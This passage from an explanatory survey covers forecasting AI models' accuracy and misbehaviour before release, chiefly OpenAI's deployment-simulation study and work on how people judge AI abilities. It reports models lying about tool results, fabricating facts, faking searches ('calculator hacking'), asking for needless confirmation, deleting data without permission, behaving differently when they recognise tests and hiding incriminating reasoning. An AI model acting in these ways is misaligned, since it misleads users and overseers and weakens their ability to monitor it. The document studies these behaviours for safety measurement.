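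The choice of questions limits the results more. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 questions and removed those that GPT-4o marked as very ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered in the source. They then dropped about 12% of the rest because two language models could not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. All the remaining questions are text with a definite, checkable answer. This makes the measurements cleaner, but many real requests are vague, have several acceptable answers, or require the model to use other software over many steps. A random forest trained on the remaining questions was trained on no similar examples, even if somebody rates these requests on the same 18 scales.

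### Forecasts from less information

Running a large model on all 16,108 ADeLe questions can take hundreds or thousands of hours on specialised processors. A reduced set of 6,179 questions, which leaves out many with nearly identical ratings, produces almost the same ability profiles.

In 2024, Pacchiardi and others tried to predict a new model's success by testing it on only about 100 reference questions. Their assessor is trained on the full results of earlier models. If the new model gets the same reference questions right and wrong as some of the earlier ones, the assessor can predict that it will resemble them on other questions too. But when the questions to be predicted differed from those in the assessor's training data, no method was clearly better than the others.

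Sharing results between models helps less when each model has already answered thousands of questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a single forest on the results of all 15 models, with the model's name as an extra input. Although it had 15 times as much data, its AUROC was 0.838 on familiar tasks and 0.735 on new benchmarks, about the same as with separate forests.

Another approach is to predict within a single subject. A method from April 2026 estimates a model's fine-grained abilities from one mathematics benchmark and uses them to predict the model's results on another. Its AUROC of about 0.77 to 0.86 isn't comparable with ADeLe's 0.747 for new benchmarks, because algebra in one benchmark is much like algebra in another, whereas ADeLe may have to predict answers about chemistry from results on law exams and date calculations. The figures also depend on the range of difficulty, since mixing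 very easy and very hard questions raises any assessor's AUROC.

Before a new benchmark's questions are written, a forecaster may have only a description of it. In September 2025, researchers tried to predict a model's score from such a description alone. This kind of forecast could help somebody decide whether the benchmark is worth building, but it can't show which questions the model will fail. The forecaster also has to judge the questions' difficulty from the description, and "questions about contract law" could mean a school quiz or a bar exam.

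The simplest method would be to have the model predict its own success. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Kadavath and others, who trained language models to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly before producing any particular answer. These estimates might have an advantage over outside ratings, because a model's internal activity could contain information about its abilities that no outside rating captures. But a model can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer, as the classifiers did with blond men.

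Schellaert and others used an outside assessor to predict the success of language models on more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Its predictions were better than those based on the models' own confidence. An assessor has the advantage of a record of where the model failed. In earlier work by some of the ADeLe researchers, a small language model used such a record to predict nearly half of a larger model's failures before the larger model had run.

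## Can a new model's misbehaviour in use be forecast from an older model's conversations?

Before releasing a model, its developer wants to know how often it will lie to users or help them do harm, as well as whether it will answer correctly. How often it does either depends partly on what people ask it, and the best guide to that is what they asked the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for turning old conversations into forecasts, called deployment simulation.

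Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They delete everything after each chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader, another language model with written instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, then checks the reply. If it finds hateful content in 25 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is that the new model will produce it at the same rate in use. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users, which shows how good the forecast was.

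The method needs no adjustment for the difference between the two models, because the new model writes the replies itself. It relies on people sending the new model much the same messages as the old one, and on the model behaving the same way in the simulation as in use. It covers only one reply per conversation, so it misses anything that develops as users respond to the new model, though in early experiments simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

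The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, the subject of the main test. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data, and the researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as making up a tool's results.

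### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The table gives some of the rates, in incidents per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means using a web browser to do sums while pretending to search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
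| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would become about three times as common. It also forecast that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

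Across 60 forecasts for three launches, two of which the researchers analysed after the fact, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88, while using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecasts gives 0.87.

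The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat these old rates. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is p and K of N replies show the behaviour, the penalty is

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N.

The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, so if neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. The simulation did much better on lying about tools, but its losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed that gain. Because the average depends so heavily on a few behaviours, the test doesn't show that the old rates are better either.

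The simulation beat the old rate more often for behaviours whose rates changed a lot. It was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls those 11 the most important to estimate correctly, and compares the simulation with the old rates only on them. By definition, the old rate is off by a factor of at least 1.5 for all 11. Before a release, a developer can't know which behaviours will change that much, only which ones the simulation predicts will. By the published figures, it predicted a change of at least that size for eight behaviours, and was closer than the old rate for four of them.

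### Forecasts from hard test prompts

OpenAI's usual safety tests include sets of hard prompts, which are real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. Models fail on these far more often than in use. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of the hard prompts for that category, but in only about 0.1% of replies to users. The test result can still be a starting point for a forecast if someone knows how the two rates are related. For each kind of harmful content, Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a line to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

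log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β.

This is like the lines that researchers fitted to image classifiers' scores, but on a logarithmic scale instead of the probit scale. If α is 1, a model that fails on twice as many hard prompts should misbehave twice as often in use.

Three models are very few for fitting a line with two unknowns. On the sexual content prompts, they failed 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the time, and in use they misbehaved at rates of 69.4, 53.0 and 88.7 per 100,000. The line slopes downwards because the models that failed the test more often misbehaved less often in use. It predicted a rate of 53.9 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 110.2.

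GPT-5.4 failed on none of the hard prompts seeking help with non-violent wrongdoing. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used (K + ½)/(N + 1) as the failure rate for K failures in N prompts, which is very small when K is 0. The earlier models had failed on 8% to 16% of these prompts, so the forecast extended the fitted line far beyond their results. The forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 11.4. No model had failed on any extremism prompt, so the test could not distinguish between the models on that topic.

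The simulation had a lower penalty than this method for 6 of the 9 kinds of content. Nearly all of its overall lead comes from the three kinds just described, so the lead may be due more to the weakness of fitting lines to three models than to the strength of the simulation.

The study's best-known result covers the 13 cases, over the three launches, in which the rate of some harmful content changed by at least 1.5 times. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties, all on extremism. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the hard prompts in seven. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. The simulation therefore seems to predict direction better than the hard prompts,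 but by a smaller margin than 92% to 54%.

### What the researchers registered, and when

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but they report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. A programming error had made the hard-prompt forecasts less accurate, and a typing error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. Correcting either mistake made the simulation look worse by comparison.

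| Version | Lower penalty than old rates | p | Lower penalty than hard prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The last p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the researchers do not count it as confirmation, because they changed the analysis after seeing the outcomes. Only the first row contains forecasts made entirely before the release, and neither of its comparisons is significant.

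The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three versions, since most of the criticism here draws on their appendix. Shorter accounts omit much of this. OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered and does not mention the revision. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 92% and the 54% but not the failure to beat the old rates.

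### Why tests can be poor comparables

Hard prompts at least come from real users. Many other safety tests use invented situations, and a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. Suppose a model deceives users in 1 of every 100 real conversations but never when it recognises a test. A test of 10,000 invented conversations would show no deception if the model recognised them all as tests, and adding more such conversations would not help.

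To see how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the full record of GPT-5.2's conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested for good behaviour, or of how someone might grade or monitor it.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Mentions a behaviour test | Thinks about grading or monitoring |
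|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Programming problems (SWE-Bench) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| Mathematics problems (AIME) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The other two sets of tests gave similar results, and the detector classified at least 98.9% of each set as tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

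A detector can succeed without the tested model noticing anything or changing its behaviour, so the model's reasoning is better evidence of both. A second model rated, from 0 to 100, how much thoughts about grading or monitoring had affected GPT-5.2's decisions. The average was about 50 in the tests for scheming and 73 in the tests for cheating, but less than 0.1 in real use. These ratings come from a language model and nobody can check them directly, but the gap is so large that a misbehaviour rate measured in such tests is a doubtful basis for a forecast.

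The simulation resembles real use much more closely, and GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested slightly less often in it than in real use. A reply in a forum discussion of the study, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggests that tool errors and unexpected file changes, which tend to make models suspect a test, may have been rarer in the simulation.

### Where the errors come from

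A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from real use or because people ask the new model different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. Write r(A → B) for the rate when model A replies in conversations that people had with model B, and r(A) for A's actual rate in use. Then

forecast / actual rate = r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

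The first bracket compares the same simulated model on two sets of conversations, and so measures the effect of differences in what people ask. The second compares the simulated model with the real one on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and so measures faults in the simulation. Suppose the actual rate is 40, the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 20, and the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations is 30. The brackets are then 1.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.75. The forecast is only a quarter too low because the two errors partly cancel.

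For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they used different software from what serves real users, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix software but can't control what people ask. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, and people may make very different requests of a model that can do new things.

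What people ask also changes while a model is in use. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but now think the most recent ones might have been better.

A developer can measure faults in the simulation before a release by simulating the old model and comparing the result with its known rate. This suggests a correction:

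corrected forecast = old model's actual rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate).

GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, below its actual rate of 56.0. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5. Multiplying GPT-5.2's actual rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives a corrected forecast for GPT-5.4 of 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the uncorrected forecast of 36.5. But across the nine kinds of harmful content with published figures, this correction would have improved four forecasts, worsened three and left two about the same. It assumes that the simulation is wrong by the same factor for both models, which is often untrue.

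Neither calculation reveals mistakes by the graders. The same graders produce the forecast and the actual rate, so if they miss a behaviour in both, the forecast looks correct. For several categories, such as fabricated facts, the graders rely on the model's reasoning to show what it knew, and this may be getting less reliable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

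### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders cannot repeat the study because its conversations are private, but they can run the same simulation on public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new replies in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

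External auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning, so the researchers also hid it from the graders. The average error for the misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. The correlation between WildChat rates and rates in actual use was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Calculator hacking was about as common in GPT-5.1's replies to WildChat messages as in actual use, even though the original conversations took place years before the behaviour appeared. Old messages can therefore bring out a new fault if the fault doesn't depend on a new kind of request.

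WildChat works less well for predicting behaviour involving tools and long tasks, which its mostly short conversations hardly cover. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such categories as for the rest. This ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all the misaligned behaviours, including these six, unless they calculated the two averages differently.

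Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also appear in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in staged conversations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. But no company can see how often a competitor's model misbehaves in use, so nobody has checked either ranking against actual rates. They suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the serious misconduct that Petri aims to find.

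### Agents and later models

Simulation is harder when the model acts as an agent, for example by editing files and running programs over hundreds of steps. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict, so Williams and colleagues have a second language model simulate the result of each action. This second model has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of similar actions and read-only versions of online services.

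The test used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to coding agents. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of the information, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what random guessing would produce. A better judge might still notice differences, and the judge and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4.

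OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts, but checking them has been difficult. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated rates of disallowed content from conversations with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company had since changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison with the actual rates to be feasible. A forecast can only be checked if the developer keeps a working copy of the method that produced it, or at least measures the outcome in the same way.

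For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI compared the new model's simulated rates with GPT-5.5's, so that errors common to both simulations would cancel out. OpenAI forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with 40% more sexual content and roughly 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health. The statistical test used to identify these two changes would flag about one in ten categories even if nothing had changed, so one of them could easily be noise.

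The card also reports that the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This error covers only the second bracket of the decomposition, so it does not measure the effect of changes in what people ask.

OpenAI has roughly checked its forecast for coding agents used inside the company. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use. The simulation was somewhat less convincing than before, fooling the judge 42% of the time.

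For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found roughly half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what its alignment tests can show. Transformer, a news site, reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that this led Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, to doubt the value of its own tests.

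### Behaviour too rare to appear

Simulation can measure a behaviour only if it turns up in the sample. If a model misbehaves at rate r, the chance that n independent replies contain no case is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn). This is 5% when rn is about 3. So if someone finds no case in n replies, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about

3/n.

The rate of misbehaviour could still be 3 in 100,000 after 100,000 replies without any, or 3 in a million after a million. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure rates below about 1 in 200,000 messages.

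Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases, because someone has to notice it first. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour is almost certain to appear that often in 700,000 replies if about 20 cases are expected, a rate of roughly 0.003%. Their search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. They could test the search on only one known new behaviour, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which it would have found before the release. But that behaviour was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the search would detect something that appeared only ten times.

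Researchers can measure rarer behaviour by sampling more heavily where it is likely and correcting for this, again with importance weighting. Williams and colleagues propose this for future versions, citing the 2026 tail-risk estimates of Angell and colleagues among other work. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are about dangerous chemicals, and a simulation of 100,000 of these produces 50 harmful replies, a rate of 0.05%. Conversations about dangerous chemicals then add 0.1% × 0.05% to the overall rate, or one harmful reply in 2 million conversations. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include only about 100 on dangerous chemicals and would almost certainly contain none of these harmful replies.

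This is the overall rate only if the behaviour never occurs elsewhere. Even if 100,000 simulated conversations on other subjects contain no case, the rate there could still be 3 in 100,000, which is 60 times as high. The method is therefore most useful when there is good reason to think the danger is confined to an identifiable group.

In their 2025 paper on rare behaviour, Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the worst prompts in a test. They estimate the probability that each prompt leads to misbehaviour, even when that probability is tiny, rather than just recording whether it did. For a particular harmful answer, this is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive piece of the text. For a looser category of behaviour, one can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt.

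They found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way with the number of prompts. If p is the highest probability to expect among n prompts, then for large n, approximately,

−log(−log p) = a × log n + b,

where a and b come from a line fitted to the worst prompts in the test. Suppose the worst of 10 prompts produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁹, the worst of 100 with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. Each time the number of prompts rises tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 9 to 6 to 4. If this continues, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, or once in 60 tries, although anyone who ran the original 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen nothing.

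Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours including help with making dangerous chemicals. The forecasts can still fail if the worst prompts in use are of a kind the test didn't include. For example, if all 1,000 test prompts came from curious students, their probabilities would poorly predict how the model responds to somebody trying to misuse it.

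## Do people choose the right cases to generalise from?

Most people who use an AI system see it get a few things right or wrong and guess from those what else it can do, as they would with a new colleague. They never simulate its use or fit a line to other models' scores.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe why this works for colleagues. Within a field such as mathematics, we treat each person as having one level of ability and each task as having one level of difficulty. More able people do better on every task, and everybody does worse on harder ones. Suppose strong bookkeepers get 98% of easy sums and 60% of hard ones right, while weak bookkeepers get 80% and 10%. A newcomer who is equally likely to be strong or weak has a 35% chance of getting a hard sum right. If the newcomer gets an easy sum wrong, the chance that he is strong falls from 50% to 9%, because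 weak bookkeepers make such mistakes ten times as often. His chance of getting a hard sum right falls to about 15%, whereas a mistake on a hard sum would have lowered it only to 25%.

Reasoning about a machine as we would about a person works only if the machine finds the same tasks hard and its skills are correlated in the same way as people's. If a system gets one sum in five wrong whether the sums are easy or hard, a mistake on an easy sum is no stronger evidence of low ability than a mistake on a hard one. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over between tasks are very inaccurate, because AI systems lack some of the processes behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own work and changing approach after repeated failures.

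### Guessing from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured what people infer from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey used 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles, and produced 18,972 examples.

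When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. On 492 test pairs, BERT predicted whether people would revise their estimates with an AUROC of 0.81, so people are fairly consistent about which cases they treat as comparable. They also react more to failure, with BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaging 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

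People can generalise consistently and still choose the wrong cases. Those who saw a correct answer to a puzzle about footballers swapping positions became more confident that a nearly identical puzzle would also be answered correctly, but Llama-2-70B, which got the first puzzle right, got the second wrong. A similarity measure based on the questions' wording would probably have led to the same wrong prediction.

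Such mistakes can make a better model less accurate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who asks the first model only arithmetic questions gets correct answers 100% of the time. If the user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and then asks it all three kinds of question in equal numbers, only 67% of its answers are correct.

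To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared BERT's estimates of people's expectations with the answers of eight models. If b is the expected chance of success, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question scores

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

and they divide the total by its highest possible value. The weight α is the cost of trusting a wrong answer relative to the cost of missing a right one. Setting α to 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, and setting it to 99 suits one who insists on 99%. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight for the first user, at 0.569, and the lowest for the second, at 0.379. The best score for the second user was 0.392, from Alpaca, a much smaller model.

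The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences, but the evidence is weak. When α is 99, the score is almost entirely the average of 1 − b over the questions the model got wrong. People therefore expected a success rate of just over 60% on those questions for every model, and only a percentage point or two more for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. The comparison used 500 randomly sampled pairs, so a gap that small could be due to chance. Most random pairs also don't change people's expectations, so the scores largely reflect what people expected before they saw any answer.

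### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, August 2023 version) 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, and it failed about as often on problems that adults found easy as on those they found hard.

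They then paid 911 people to try some of these problems and predict ChatGPT's results on them. Participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right, which was too high, but only 65% of the hardest, which was too low. How much a single result changed their expectations also depended on how hard the problem was for people. By the researchers' fitted line, a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

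How hard people find a question is sometimes a useful guide to whether an AI system will answer it correctly. The demand ratings in ADeLe, whose levels roughly reflect how many people could answer a question, predict many models' successes fairly well. But those ratings cover a much wider range of questions than school mathematics, and the researchers checked them against each model's results.

People project other human traits onto AI systems too. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user, and their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that participants took about 30 points off an AI's rating when it missed a person who was barely visible, and about 12 more when a human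 would have seen the person easily.

Projection can lead people to assign an AI the wrong tasks. Someone who believes in a single scale of ability and sees an AI outperform people on hard tasks will conclude that it is also better at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux designed an experiment in which that conclusion was false. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw each result. They then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would yield an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all.

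For 59 participants, the researchers called the AI Morgan, gave it a human-like logo and made its sample answer appear as if somebody were typing it. For another 58, they described it as a black box. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% divided the work correctly, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also made participants less likely to give the AI everything, but no more likely to divide the work correctly. The researchers think many of those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they made this clearer in the second sample.

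Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment on trust and use with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to one from a stock of questions whose answers people have checked. When the match is wrong, the parent gets a sound answer to a different question. The experiment showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful exchanges and then two useless ones. One group saw understandable errors and the other saw strange ones. For example, when the question was which brand of car seat to buy, the first group saw advice on where to install a car seat, and the second saw a discussion of baby food brands. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

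People's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange errors than after the understandable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. Given a choice between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of articles, 39% chose Dewey after the strange errors and 49% after the understandable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who saw the strange errors used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of those who saw the understandable ones. These percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the size of the effect on actual use is very uncertain.

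A more recent experiment found little sign of projection. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

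Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept errors no human would make if they can see the pattern. People know what calculators can do, for example, even though calculators are unlike people. In this experiment, the pattern was easy to spot because participants saw the diagrams in order of complexity, followed by a summary of the results. Someone who has seen only one answer has much less evidence and may judge the system by what would be true of a person.

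### Teaching people where a model fails

In 2023, Mozannar and others tested whether telling people about a model's pattern of errors helps them use it. Their program grouped questions on which GPT-3.5-turbo did well or badly and described each group in words. Studying these descriptions did not make participants more accurate when they later answered questions with the model's help.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue that this was the wrong measure, because a person may know the model is probably wrong and still have no better answer. They asked 20 people whether they would rely on the model for each of 20 questions, taught them the same descriptions, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating the model's errors. But the study had no comparison group that repeated the questions without the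 lesson, and the participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends.

The lesson also made some predictions worse. Participants' accuracy in anticipating errors fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% on global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics. Stringham and colleagues found that participants seemed to have matched the moral and machine learning questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. People given a list of known weaknesses still have to judge which new cases resemble them.

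Better models may have fewer error patterns that people can be taught to recognise. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so even someone who always recognised that type would have no warning of nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Explaining individual answers is not a safe alternative, because explanations can lead people to trust a model when they shouldn't, according to work by Bansal and others that Stringham and colleagues cite.

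Expertise doesn't guarantee good predictions either. In a survey before publication, safety experts reportedly failed to predict the emergent misalignment results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) extrapolates from past scores instead of relying on expert judgement. It forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of the programming problems in SWE-Bench Verified if developers put little effort into prompts and tools, and perhaps 87% if they put in more. Even if such a forecast is right, it doesn't show which problems the models will fail on.

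### Learning from experience

Practice may help people choose better cases. In the experiment with Morgan, more than half of the participants divided the work correctly after 60 rounds, despite the human-like presentation. But they learned at once whether each attempt had succeeded, and ordinary users often don't. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that in 79% of the AI's failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Some of these users may have noticed and said nothing. When the researchers replaced the old replies with ones from three current models, they found far fewer failures but still classified the vast majority of them as invisible.

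People who stop using a system stop learning about it. A parent who gives up on Dewey after two strange answers won't see the useful ones that might change her mind. And people don't always use the evidence they have. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

What people learn about a model may stop being true when the model changes. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) describes students who assumed that an AI assistant built into a programming environment could do what more capable general-purpose systems do. They needed more than five failures to revise that assumption. The paper argues that lessons about what a particular AI knows are likely to become obsolete, and that students should instead learn to adjust their expectations to each system.

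When a model improves, people who rely on their experience of the old version can miss more errors than before. Suppose a clerk has learned that a document system is right on 90% of short documents and 60% of long ones, so she checks only the long ones. If 30 of every 100 documents are short, 3 errors get past her. An update then makes the system right on 85% of documents of either length. Its total errors fall from 31 to 15 per 100 documents, but if she still checks only the long ones, 4.5 errors now get past her.

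## How far can a few labelled cases correct the estimate?

Each time a clerk checks one of a system's answers, she produces a label. If she checks the answers for a few hundred randomly chosen documents, the labels give a direct estimate of the system's accuracy in her office. They can also correct a prediction about the other documents, whether it comes from the system's confidence, an assessor or another AI model acting as a judge. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine the labels with the prediction.

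### Subtracting the predictor's average error

The method averages the predictor over many unlabelled target cases, then subtracts its average error on a small labelled sample:

estimate = (1/N) × sum of f over the N unlabelled cases − (1/n) × sum of (f − y) over the n labelled cases.

Here f is the predicted chance that the system is right about a case, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

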